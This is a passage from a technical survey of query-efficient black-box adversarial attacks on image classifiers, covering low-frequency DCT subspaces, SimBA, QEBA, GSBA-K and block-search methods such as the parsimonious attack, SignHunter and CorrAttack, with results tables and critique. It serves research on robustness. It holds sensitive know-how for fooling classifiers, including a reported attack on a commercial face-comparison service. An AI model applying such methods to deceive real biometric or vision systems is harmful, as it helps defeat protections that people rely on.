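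The boundary attack needs only labels and estimates no gradient. It starts from a random image that the classifier gets wrong. In each iteration, the attacker adds random noise, rescales the result to keep its distance from the original image the same, and then moves it slightly towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image only if the classifier still gets it wrong. In the low-frequency version, the noise is made from low-frequency cosine waves.

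Here the ratio r mattered a lot, and Guo and colleagues chose it separately for each image with a tuning method called Hyperband. They started parallel runs with r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and stopped the less successful half after every 500 iterations until one ratio remained.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the median number of queries needed to come within an L2 distance of 12.27 of the original fell from 4,020 with the pixel version to 1,128 with the low-frequency version, a factor of 3.6. A factor of two comes from halving the queries per iteration. The pixel version makes one query after adding the noise and another after moving towards the original, while the low-frequency version uses a fixed, large noise step and skips the first query. Counted in iterations, the median fell from 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8 that still combines the effects of the low-frequency waves, the fixed step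 and the choice of r for each image. At a smaller L2 distance of 6.98, the mean fell from 14,217 to 2,926 queries, a factor of 4.9 in queries and 2.4 in iterations.

It is also unclear how queries were counted under Hyperband. At least four runs go on in parallel, so the first halving comes after 2,000 queries or more. If the median of 1,128 queries includes all runs, the attack solved most images before Hyperband dropped any ratio. If it includes only the surviving run, the true query count was higher.

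Guo and colleagues report that, with fixed ratios, high values of r brought the image closer to the original quickly and then stalled, while low values were slower but eventually got closer. Calculations from the captured shares suggest the opposite, because a small subspace is quick to explore but limits how close the image can get. A random walk along a curved boundary may behave differently from a gradient estimate, or the description may have the two cases swapped.

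The effect of frequency is clearer when a defence filters the image first. JPEG compression stores high frequencies only coarsely. Against a classifier that JPEG-compressed its inputs, the pixel version made no progress, while the low-frequency version reduced the average squared change to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries. The same happened when the defence reduced each colour value to 3 bits.

### SimBA: one wave at a time

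An attacker who sees scores can also skip the gradient estimate and keep any change that lowers the score of the correct class. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) built the SimBA attack on this idea in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. SimBA needs a list of perpendicular directions of length 1 and a step size ε, which they set to 0.2.

1. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
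2. Query the current image plus εq. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise query the current image minus εq, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither helps, discard q. Continue with the next direction until the predicted class changes.

The list can consist of single pixel values or of cosine waves. With cosine waves the attack is called SimBA-DCT.

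Perpendicular directions guarantee that no step undoes an earlier one. Once the attacker accepts a step along q, the perturbation has a component of ε or −ε along q, and no later step can change it, because every later direction is perpendicular to q and q itself never comes up again. The squared lengths of the steps add up, so after T accepted steps the perturbation has a length of exactly

ε√T.

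For example, 225 accepted steps give a length of 3. Overlapping directions could partly cancel and waste queries, or reinforce each other and use more of the L2 length. However, the guarantee covers only the perturbation. A wave that lowered the probability early in the attack may raise it later, once other changes have moved the image, and SimBA does not recheck earlier steps.

SimBA-DCT picks waves at random from the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds the next 1/32 whenever it runs out, so the order is not strictly from low to high frequency. The first pool has 2,352 waves if the eighth applies to each side of the grid, as in the 2018 attacks, or 18,816 if it applies to the total number of waves. At roughly 1.5 queries per direction, the median untargeted attack ends after about 400 waves, well within the first pool either way.

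Guo and colleagues compared the two lists on ResNet-50 classifiers, with 1,000 images for each task.

| Task | Directions | Median queries | Mean queries | Mean L2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | cosines | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| ImageNet, targeted | pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
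| ImageNet, targeted | cosines | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | pixels | 297 | 322 | 2.04 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | cosines | 312 | 353 | 2.21 | 100% |

On ImageNet, using low-frequency cosines instead of pixels reduces the median number of queries by a factor of 1.6 for untargeted attacks and 1.45 for targeted ones. In the targeted case it also raises the mean, because a few images take very many queries. About 2.5% of the images remained unsolved after 60,000 queries, although the pixel version succeeded on every image. For some images, this search apparently cannot find an adversarial perturbation made of low-frequency cosines. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, cosines do not reduce the number of queries.

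Single low-frequency cosine waves are also more reliable attack directions than single pixels. When Guo and colleagues picked directions at random, adding or subtracting a wave lowered the correct class's probability in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for a pixel, and the average drop was larger for waves.

The saving in queries looks small next to αd/m, but SimBA's fixed step size changes the arithmetic. For a linear loss, each accepted step lowers the score in proportion to the typical size of the gradient's component along q, which is proportional to √(α/m) for slow waves and √(1/d) for pixels. The number of steps needed for a given drop therefore falls only by a factor of

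√(αd/m),

and the perturbation gets shorter as well. The measurements fit this pattern. The number of accepted steps is the squared length divided by ε², so the mean lengths of 3.98 and 3.06 imply about 1.7 times as many steps for pixels, close to the ratio of 1.6 between the medians. Squaring gives a value for αd/m of only about 2.7. With a pool of 2,352 waves, that would mean a captured share of just 4%. With 18,816 waves, it would be about a third. The first figure is hard to square with the 25% of Li and colleagues, so either the pool was the larger one or, as with the tiles in the bandit attack, the linear model promises more than the attack delivers.

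A cosine step also changes each pixel very little. In a 224 × 224 channel, a step of length 0.2 changes no value by more than 0.0018, which is less than half a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. A pixel step of the same length changes one value by 51 levels. If the attacker has to submit 8-bit images, rounding erases the first cosine step.

Guo and colleagues also report that SimBA needs a quarter to a third as many queries as the bandit attack. In their run, the bandit attack averaged 5,251 queries on ResNet-50 and succeeded on 80.5% of the images. Those figures are far worse than both the original and the corrected L2 results for the bandit attack on the same type of network, so the comparison deserves little weight. The comparison between pixels and cosines is more reliable, because the two versions of SimBA differ only in the list of directions.

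### The spectrum of a tile

How different are cosines from tiles? Take a row of pixels divided into tiles of s pixels, and one cosine wave of frequency f and length 1. Averaging the wave over each tile keeps a share of its squared length equal to

sin²(πsf) / (s² sin²(πf)).

This expression is a squared Dirichlet kernel, scaled to equal 1 at f = 0. If every tile gets an independent random value, the pattern's average power at frequency f is also proportional to this expression.

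Averaging over six-pixel tiles leaves waves much longer than six pixels almost unchanged, but removes a wave that repeats every six pixels because each tile averages over a full cycle. Between these wavelengths, the remaining amplitude falls gradually as the waves get shorter. Below six pixels, it rises again in a series of smaller humps, which come from the sharp jumps at the tile borders.

Tiles of s pixels reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of s in a row. The slowest 1/s of the cosine waves form a subspace of the same size, with a cutoff at f = 1/(2s). To find how much of a random tiled pattern lies below that cutoff, integrate the kernel from −1/(2s) to 1/(2s) and divide by its integral over all frequencies. For large tiles the ratio approaches

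(2/π) (Si(π) − 2/π) = 0.774,

where Si is the sine integral, the area under sin(x)/x from 0 to the given point. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical shares multiply.

| Tile width | Power below the cutoff, one dimension | Power in the low-frequency block, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 82% | 67% |
| 6 pixels | 78% | 61% |
| very large | 77% | 60% |

Tiling is only an approximate low-pass filter, because about 40% of a tiled pattern's power lies outside the block of low-frequency cosines with the same number of dimensions. Much of that 40% is close to the cutoff, however. For large tiles, a block twice as wide in each direction contains about 82% of the total power.

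This also limits how much an attacker can gain by replacing tiles with cosines. Suppose the gradient's power is constant up to some frequency in each direction and zero beyond it. If that frequency equals the cutoff of the cosine basis, the cosines capture the whole gradient and the tiles capture 60%, so tiles need about 1.7 times as many queries. The gap is smaller if the gradient's frequency limit is above or below the cutoff. Real gradients are less simple, but a large difference between tiles and cosines in an experiment would be hard to explain by smoothness alone.

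Linear interpolation between random values on a coarse grid is much closer to a true low-pass filter than repeating those values in blocks. It squares the frequency response of the block kernel, which puts about 95% of the power below the cutoff in one dimension and about 90% in two.

### Gradient estimates at the decision boundary

Li and colleagues compare three subspaces in QEBA, their label-only attack, including interpolated noise and low-frequency cosines. QEBA extends HopSkipJump, which samples directions from the full image space. Each round estimates a gradient, takes a step and runs a binary search, as is usual for label-only attacks.

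To estimate the gradient, the attacker draws 100 random directions of length 1 in the subspace, moves the boundary image a tiny distance along each one, and queries the classifier on each resulting image. A direction gets a weight of +1 if the classifier returns the desired wrong class and −1 otherwise. The gradient estimate is the average of the weighted directions. In round t, the attacker takes a step along this estimate, with length equal to the current distance to the original image divided by √t.

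The weights are informative because the image lies on the boundary. A probe that moves towards the wrong class's region lands inside it, while a probe in the opposite direction lands outside. Away from the boundary, all 100 probes would return the same label, so their average would be noise.

All three subspaces have 9,408 dimensions. For the resized subspace, the attacker draws noise on a grid of 56 × 56 points per channel and enlarges it by interpolation. The DCT subspace consists of the 56 × 56 lowest-frequency cosine waves per channel. The third comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Li and colleagues computed gradients of five other ImageNet classifiers on 280,000 images and applied PCA to those gradients. This requires white-box access to the five classifiers, but not to the one under attack.

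They attacked a ResNet-18 classifier on 50 pairs of ImageNet images. The table shows how often each version came within a given L2 distance of the original image. These distances are converted from their thresholds for the mean squared change.

| Queries | L2 distance | Full space | Resized | DCT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
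| 20,000 | 12.3 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 3.9 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

Results for the resized and DCT subspaces never differ by more than four percentage points, or two image pairs. Li and colleagues attribute this to both subspaces' reliance on local continuity. Their explanation can be made more precise, since about 90% of the power of interpolated noise lies in the low-frequency block.

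PCA does no better, although its components are chosen to capture as much as possible of the gradients they are computed from. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 images are too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions. Low-frequency cosines may also already be close to the best choice. If the statistics of a set of images are the same at every position, their principal components are waves, and PCA would mostly reproduce the cosines.

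The subspaces save fewer queries than the fourfold reduction expected from a captured share of 25%. With 10,000 queries, the resized version comes within a distance of 3.9 slightly more often than the full-space version does with 20,000, a saving of about a factor of 2. For the distance of 12.3, interpolating between the rows gives a factor of about 1.5 at a success rate of 50%. The batch size may explain the difference. QEBA still uses 100 directions, so a fourfold gain in the squared cosine only doubles the cosine. If each round's progress is proportional to the cosine, the attack needs half as many rounds. The binary searches also take about the same number of queries in every subspace.

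The subspace restricts the steps but not the whole perturbation. The attack starts from a different photograph, and faint traces of it remain until the steps and searches remove them. Li and colleagues attacked a commercial face-comparison service by starting from a man's portrait and moving towards a woman's. In the full-space attack, the man's eyes were still visible as a second pair after thousands of queries. Because such services accept only 8-bit images, QEBA rounds each probe before sending it and uses the rounded change in its estimate. The tiny probes in the original formula would not accurately reflect what the service received.

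### GSBA-K and the choice of cutoff

*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) returns to attacks with scores, using both the DCT restriction and the decision boundary. Its goal is harder than changing one label. The untargeted version must remove the correct class from the classifier's K highest-scoring classes, and the targeted version must fill all K places with chosen classes.

The attack first estimates the gradient at the original image from 30 random low-frequency perturbations, moves the image along the estimate, and repeats both steps until the image satisfies the goal. It then finds the boundary by binary search and estimates the gradient there, this time weighting each perturbation by the scores instead of by +1 or −1. Next, it follows a semicircular path to a boundary point closer to the original. For targeted attacks, it gives more weight to perturbations that raise the scores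 of more target classes.

The attack keeps the lowest 1/f of the waves in each direction, where f is the reduction factor, so f = 4 keeps 6.25% of them, the same 9,408 dimensions as in QEBA. Reza and colleagues varied f in targeted attacks with K = 2 on 100 ImageNet images, against ResNet-50. An attack counted as successful if the L2 length of its perturbation stayed below 20.

| f | Dimensions | Median length, 4,000 queries | Median length, 8,000 queries | Success, 4,000 queries | Success, 8,000 queries |
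|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 15.82 | 10.30 | 47% | 89% |
| 2 | 37,632 | 12.55 | 8.47 | 59% | 94% |
| 3 | about 16,700 | 11.74 | 7.05 | 64% | 95% |
| 4 | 9,408 | 9.29 | 5.72 | 72% | 99% |
| 6 | about 4,200 | 11.72 | 6.40 | 66% | 97% |
| 8 | 2,352 | 10.22 | 6.92 | 68% | 96% |

This test is cleaner than the comparison of the two boundary attacks because only the cutoff changes. Every restricted version does better than the full-space version. With f = 4, the attack reaches a smaller distance in 4,000 queries (9.29) than the full-space version does in 8,000 (10.30), so the restriction reduces the number of queries needed by a factor of slightly more than 2, about as much as in QEBA.

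The best cutoff is less certain than the table suggests. At 4,000 queries, f = 6 does worse than both f = 4 and f = 8, which looks like chance variation among 100 images. Still, the smallest subspaces do not perform best. Each estimate uses far fewer directions than the subspace has dimensions, so if the gradient's power fell steadily with frequency, f = 8 should have the advantage. Either the power is fairly level across the slowest waves, which would fit the peak at r = 1/8 in the random-noise experiment, or 2,352 waves are too few to build a short perturbation for two target classes at once.

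Reza and colleagues also compared GSBA-K with the Square Attack, which uses local squares instead of waves. In untargeted attacks (K = 1) with an L2 bound of 2 and 1,000 queries, the two succeeded almost equally often, on 50.4% and 50.7% of the images. With a tighter bound of 1 and a larger budget of 30,000 queries, GSBA-K succeeded on 87.9% and the Square Attack on 76.1%. In targeted attacks with a bound of 4 and 10,000 queries, GSBA-K succeeded on 71.6% and the Square Attack on 35.5%. The two methods differ in almost everything, including how they use the boundary, so these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of cosines alone.

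The same experiments include SimBA-DCT, with its step size halved to 0.1. Reza and colleagues point out that SimBA-DCT stops when it runs out of queries, however long the perturbation is, so its published success rates can be misleading. With the original settings of ε = 0.2 and 10,000 steps, a perturbation could reach a length of 20 and still count as a success.

### Attacks that keep or drop the cosines

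Other attacks use low frequencies more loosely. *GSBA^K* describes *Projection Probability Driven Black Box Attack* (2020) as a score-based attack that searches through a matrix of low-frequency patterns. The attacker also records which changes have helped so far and tries similar ones more often. The 2020 paper reports using up to 24% fewer queries than earlier attacks.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the DCT only to choose a starting direction for a label-only attack. The attacker splits the original image into blocks, measures how its content is distributed over the frequencies, and draws the starting direction from a matching distribution, which requires no queries. The paper reports that this direction starts closer to the decision boundary than a random one and better matches the sign of the true gradient. The subsequent search flips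 signs and is not restricted to low frequencies.

*AdvSplat* (2026) applies the low-frequency form of NES beyond classifiers, to models that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to the lowest-frequency DCT coefficients of each image block and estimates the gradient as in NES. Each step then follows the sign of the estimate, which reintroduces high frequencies.

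Some label-only work has moved to other ways of saving queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which studies attacks where some queries cost more than others, says that later research concentrated on the geometry of the boundary because gradient estimates need so many queries. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) uses an evolution strategy, which improves a whole population of candidate images at once. It leaves the choice of subspace open and tests four ways of reducing the number of dimensions. Its largest stated gain, however, comes from a querying scheme that fits 80% more iterations into the same budget.

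*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches in a latent space, a compressed representation of images learned by a neural network, instead of using pixels or cosines. The paper's main criticism of earlier latent-space attacks is that they lose visual fidelity when the attacker sees only labels. A fixed set of cosines avoids this problem because it can reproduce any image exactly when the attacker includes all the waves.

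## Coarse-to-fine block search

A small search subspace may contain no adversarial perturbation for some images, as SimBA-DCT's unsuccessful targeted attacks suggest. To avoid fixing the subspace size in advance, an attacker can start with a few large blocks and divide them only if the attack has not yet succeeded.

### ZOO's growing grid

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used this idea in an early score-based attack. The attacker optimizes a small perturbation image and enlarges it to the size of the input by interpolation. In each iteration, the attacker picks 128 values of the small image at random, estimates the derivative for each by two-sided finite differences, which takes 256 queries in total, and updates only those values.

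For difficult targeted attacks on Inception-v3, the attacker increases the resolution of the small image in two steps. At each step, the attacker enlarges the perturbation found so far and uses it as the starting point on the finer grid.

| Iterations | Grid | Variables | Iterations for one pass over all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2,000 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 24 |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 96 |
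| 10,000 to 20,000 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 384 |

Chen and colleagues tested this schedule on a single image, a bagel that they wanted the network to classify as a grand piano. They chose it because an untargeted attack on the coarsest grid had already failed. With the growing grid, the attack succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without it, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations, and its objective ended at 62.4 instead of 11.7. They also sampled variables more often in regions where the perturbation had already changed most. Leaving out this step delayed success to iteration 17,403, so the growing grid mattered far more, at least for this image.

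Many images can be attacked without the finer grids. In untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet images, the 32 × 32 grid alone gave a success rate of 88.9% within 1,500 iterations. The perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.2, about three times that of a white-box attack.

### Corners of the L-infinity box

Moon and colleagues kept the growing grid in their parsimonious attack but dropped the gradient estimate. They rely on a property of the L-infinity bound, which confines the perturbation to a box with sides of length 2ε. If the loss is linear, the best perturbation changes every value by +ε or −ε, according to the sign of its gradient entry. This puts it at a corner of the box, and the loss rises by

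ε Σ|gᵢ|.

To check this on real networks, Moon and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD). This white-box attack repeatedly takes a small step along the sign of the true gradient and clips the result to the bound. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most perturbation values ended at +ε or −ε. PGD itself may make this outcome more likely, because a value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by a fixed amount at every step until it hits the bound.

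When all the values in a block share one sign, the rise becomes ε times the sum of the absolute values of the blocks' total gradients. A block achieves its full possible rise as long as its gradient entries agree in sign, even if their sizes differ. For a block with entries 3, 1, 2, 2, the total is 8, the same as the sum of the absolute values. For 3, −1, −2, 2, the absolute values still sum to 8 but the total is 2, so the block achieves a quarter of the possible rise.

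If the gradient has no spatial structure and its entries are independent Gaussian numbers, m equal blocks reach a fraction √(m/d) of the rise available to an attacker who knows every sign. Following the signs of a gradient estimated from m random directions gives the same fraction, so blocks need smooth gradients to do better than random directions. Even without smoothness, blocks beat single pixels, because testing m pixels one at a time reaches only a fraction m/d.

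### The parsimonious attack

For ImageNet, Moon and colleagues use a perturbation grid of 256 × 256 pixels and enlarge it to 299 × 299 by copying the nearest value. The search starts with blocks 32 pixels wide on this grid, or about 37 pixels wide in the image.

1. Set every block to −ε.
2. Take a batch of 64 blocks. For each block at −ε, query the image with that block switched to +ε and record the change in loss, which is the block's marginal gain.
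3. Take the block with the largest recorded gain and measure it again on the current image. If the new gain is positive and at least as large as the next recorded gain, keep the switch. If it is the largest but not positive, end the insertion stage. Otherwise, return the block to the list with its new gain.
4. Run the same procedure in reverse, switching blocks from +ε back to −ε where this raises the loss.
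5. After all the batches, split every block into four and repeat from step 2, keeping the current signs.

The attack ends as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image. Each query tests a perturbation at the full size of the bound, so any query can complete the attack.

Step 3 is called lazy greedy insertion. An ordinary greedy search would remeasure every remaining block after each switch. For a batch of 64 blocks with 32 useful switches, that takes 1,584 queries. The lazy version measures each block once and then rechecks only the leading candidate, so it takes 97 queries at best.

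This shortcut is safe if the function is submodular, meaning that a block's gain never grows as the attacker switches other blocks. An old gain is then an upper limit on the current one, and a block that still leads after a recheck must be the best choice. Moon and colleagues show that the loss is not submodular in general. Take two pixel values x₁ and x₂, each of which can be −1 or +1, and the loss

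log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)).

Switching the second value from −1 to +1 raises the loss by 0.57 when the first value is −1 and by 1.43 when the first value is +1.

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier, and it curves upwards as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct class, so gains can easily grow during an attack. In the example, switching either value raises the loss regardless of the other, so the attacker finds the best corner whichever value it switches first. This may be why greedy search works even when gains grow. The search needs the sign of each block's gain to be mostly independent of the other blocks, which is a weaker condition than submodularity.

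The theoretical guarantee is less helpful. For a non-negative submodular function, a full local search reaches at least a third of the best possible value, either with its final set or with every sign in that set reversed. Moon and colleagues extend this to approximately submodular functions by subtracting a penalty. The penalty is the largest amount by which the joint gain of two blocks exceeds the sum of their separate gains, multiplied by a factor that grows with the square of the number of blocks. Suppose there are 192 blocks, the solution found and the best solution each set half of them to +ε, and half of those are the same in both. The factor is then about 9,200, so if the best loss is 9, an excess of 0.001 for a single pair of blocks makes the bound vacuous. The practical attack also runs insertion and deletion only once per batch, so it may not reach the local optimum that the theorem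 assumes.

The empirical evidence is better. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy insertion generally reached a loss comparable to PGD's, and the full local search reached a slightly higher loss.

### How far down the grid an attack gets

Each split multiplies the number of blocks by four. The last column applies the √(m/d) baseline for a gradient without spatial structure.

| Block width on the 256-pixel grid | Blocks | Total blocks so far | Share of the possible rise without structure |
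|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 | 192 | 2.7% |
| 16 | 768 | 960 | 5.4% |
| 8 | 3,072 | 4,032 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 12,288 | 16,320 | 21.4% |

In untargeted attacks with a bound of 0.05, the median was 237 queries. If half of the 64 blocks in a batch end at +ε, insertion takes at least 97 queries and deletion another 33. The 192 coarsest blocks make up three batches, which then take about 390 queries, so the median attack probably succeeds before finishing them. An attack that takes the mean of 722 queries would still be using 16-pixel blocks. With a cap of 10,000 queries, no attack can finish the 4-pixel grid. Moon and colleagues also say that most attacks end at an early stage.

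Large blocks are therefore enough for most images at this bound. But the early successes could be due to smooth gradients, large steps, or both, since every switch changes more than a thousand pixels by 0.1, twice the bound.

### Results of the parsimonious attack

Moon and colleagues compared their attack with the tiled bandit attack on Inception-v3, allowing up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

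| Task | Bound | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.05 | bandit | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
| Untargeted | 0.05 | parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |
| Untargeted | 0.03 | bandit | 91.3% | 1,382 | 520 | 774 |
| Untargeted | 0.03 | parsimonious | 95.9% | 1,129 | 420 | 537 |
| Untargeted | 0.01 | bandit | 72.4% | 2,318 | 1,374 | 1,052 |
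| Untargeted | 0.01 | parsimonious | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 | 852 |
| Targeted | 0.05 | bandit | 92.3% | 26,421 | 18,642 | 26,421 |
| Targeted | 0.05 | parsimonious | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 | 7,371 |

As the bound tightens, the parsimonious attack's lead over the bandit attack in success rate grows from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points, but its advantage shrinks by other measures. On the images that NES solved, it is 1.6 times faster than the bandit attack at a bound of 0.05 but only 1.2 times faster at 0.01. The bandit attack fails 3.4 times as often as the parsimonious attack at the looser bound and 1.5 times as often at the tighter one. A tighter bound makes each switch smaller, so a coarse pattern is less likely to be enough.

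The gain is largest for targeted attacks, where the median query count for NES was 2.4 times that of the parsimonious attack. The parsimonious attack has probably reached the 8-pixel blocks by its median of 5,373 queries. A grid that becomes finer during the search may therefore suit long attacks better than the bandit attack's fixed tiles, although the two attacks also differ in how they search.

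On CIFAR-10, Moon and colleagues attacked a network trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks. The first blocks were four pixels wide, again giving 192 blocks, and two splits reduced them to single pixels. With a bound of 8 brightness levels and a cap of 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 48.0% of 1,000 images, compared with 38.6% for the bandit attack and 47.2% for white-box PGD with 20 steps. The lead over PGD is eight images, well within chance variation, and PGD with more steps or several starting points might do better. Matching a 20-step white-box attack with a median of 356 queries is still a strong result.

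The initial block size is the attack's only tuned setting. Moon and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 pixels on ImageNet and found that the success rate stayed high and varied less than when they changed three settings of the bandit attack. This is expected because starting at 128 pixels only adds stages of 12 and 48 blocks before the usual 192. They did not test a start at 8 pixels or 1 pixel, which would have shown how many queries the coarse stages save. Among these attacks, the most direct test of the growing grid is still the one in *ZOO*, which used a single image of a bagel.

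Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) compared five attacks on the same ResNet-50 networks in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*. The two attacks that search only corners generally did best. These were the parsimonious attack and the Square Attack, which places its squares freely. The Square Attack did better on ordinary networks, and the parsimonious attack did better on adversarially trained ones. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network with a bound of 0.1, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 33% of the images within 15,000 queries, compared with 7% for the Square Attack.

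Ughi and colleagues' own attack also refines a grid of blocks, starting from 2 × 2 × 3, but it fits a linear model to the queried losses and allows values inside the box, not only at its corners. It did comparatively well at small bounds, so restricting values to the corners seems most useful when the bound is large. They also found that their attack succeeded more often on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when it began with high-contrast parts of the image instead of randomly chosen ones.

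### SignHunter and the shape of its segments

A corner search can use blocks that aren't square. SignHunter, the attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), treats the whole perturbation as one vector of signs. It starts from some sign vector and flips all of it, then each half in turn, each quarter, each eighth and so on. It keeps a flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far.

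If the loss is linear within the perturbation bound, a complete search recovers the sign of every gradient component. The attack is then at least as strong as a single white-box step along those signs. A complete search takes about 2d queries, or 536,406 for Inception-v3, so real attacks stop much earlier.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe SignHunter as free of any prior about the data. Whether it is depends on the starting vector and on how the image is flattened into a vector. They describe a random start in the text but give all ones as an example in the pseudocode. With a random start, flipping a segment replaces one patch of pixel noise with another. Such a flip has no larger effect when the gradient is smooth than when it has no structure, so the segment's shape hardly matters. With an all-ones start, every segment has a uniform sign, and the search favours whatever patterns the segments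 form.

Programs commonly store an image row by row, with the three colour values of each pixel next to each other. In this layout, one row of an Inception-v3 input fills 897 vector entries, and the segments are horizontal bands across all three colours.

| Segments | Queries to finish this level | Values per segment | Rows per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31 | 16,763 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 255 | 2,096 | 2.3 |
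| 256 | 511 | 1,048 | 1.2 |
| 512 | 1,023 | 524 | 0.6 |

If the program instead stores one colour channel after another, a row has only 299 entries and the bands are three times as tall, but most of them cover a single colour. In either layout, a uniform start produces patterns that vary slowly from left to right and increasingly fast from top to bottom, whereas the square blocks of the parsimonious attack shrink equally in both directions.

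The published version of *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020) reports a mean of 579 queries for SignHunter on a standard ImageNet model. At that point the segments are about half a row long, or nearly two rows of one colour. The mean is roughly a third of the 1,660 queries that Moon and colleagues measured for NES. The two methods would not differ in this way if the loss were linear and the gradient unstructured. After q queries, SignHunter would have tested about q/2 segments at the current level and NES would have measured q/2 directions, and both would reach the same fraction, √(q/2d). SignHunter's lead must therefore come from smoothness, from testing perturbations at full size, or from inefficiencies in how NES uses its estimates. Comparing random and uniform starts would help distinguish these explanations.

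Some images need very few flips. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several other networks, with a bound of 0.0625. Its error rate rose from 26.7% to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.8% after 1,000. In 20 queries, the search gets only as far as the sixteenths, which are at least 18 rows tall in the row-by-row layout. The experiment had no control with 20 random sign patterns, which might also cause some errors.

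SignHunter does less well under an L2 bound, where the bandit attack needs fewer queries on ImageNet at success rates above about 35%. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly point out that SignHunter has to spread the L2 length evenly over all values. They suggest adding a prior about the data by grouping pixels by image region instead of by equal lengths of the vector.

### CorrAttack: predicting which block to switch

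The parsimonious attack measures all 64 blocks in a batch before it keeps any switch. If neighbouring blocks have similar gains, many of these measurements are redundant. *CORRATTACK* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) uses a Gaussian process to predict the gains of untested blocks. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes similar inputs give similar outputs, and it returns a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ. The inputs are a block's row, column and colour channel, and the first principal component of its image content, which summarises that content in one number.

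The attacker tests about 3% of the blocks, fits the model, and then chooses the block with the highest expected improvement,

σ(γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)), with γ = (μ − best gain so far)/σ,

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of γ. This favours blocks with a high predicted gain but also blocks about which the model is still uncertain. After a successful change, the attacker discards the measurements from nearby blocks, because their gains may have changed. The oldest measurements also drop out over time. When the expected improvement falls below a threshold for every block, the attacker splits the blocks and builds a new model.

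Huang and colleagues show for one ImageNet image that neighbouring blocks affect the loss similarly, and that changing one block mainly alters the effects of nearby blocks. They attribute this to the local operations of convolutional networks. The weak interaction between distant blocks would also explain why the parsimonious attack works without submodularity.

They tested two versions. The small-step version tries changes of +0.03 and −0.03 on each block, using two queries per block. The flip version starts from random signs and switches blocks between −ε and +ε. The table gives success rates and mean query counts at a bound of 0.05, with a cap of 10,000 queries.

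| Task | Network | Parsimonious | CorrAttack, small steps | CorrAttack, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | VGG16 | 100%, 365 | 100%, 389 | 100%, 130 |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | 99.7%, 432 | 99.9%, 419 | 100%, 150 |
| Untargeted | DenseNet-121 | 100%, 387 | 99.9%, 334 | 100%, 113 |
| Targeted | VGG16 | 76.3%, 3,229 | 88.4%, 3,826 | 98.1%, 2,191 |
| Targeted | ResNet-50 | 64.9%, 3,403 | 81.8%, 4,064 | 96.4%, 2,531 |
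| Targeted | DenseNet-121 | 75.1%, 3,246 | 91.3%, 3,513 | 99.4%, 2,019 |

In untargeted attacks, the flip version needs about a third as many queries as the parsimonious attack. Its mean of 150 queries on ResNet-50 is close to the number of coarsest blocks, 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 for a 224-pixel image. In targeted attacks, it also succeeds on many more images within the query cap.

The two CorrAttack versions use the same blocks and the same kind of model, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effect of large steps. On ResNet-50, flips reduce the mean query count for untargeted attacks by a factor of 2.8, and none of this reduction comes from smoother patterns. Testing a block with one query instead of two could account for a factor of up to 2, which leaves a factor of at least 1.4 for the larger step, the corner restriction and the random start together.

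The ablation of the model's inputs shows a smaller effect. In targeted attacks with flips, giving the model the image content as well as the block's position reduced the mean number of queries from 2,682 to 2,531 on ResNet-50 and from 2,195 to 2,019 on DenseNet-121. Success rates rose by 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points, respectively. On VGG16 the mean fell only from 2,233 to 2,191, and with small steps the extra input made little difference on any network.

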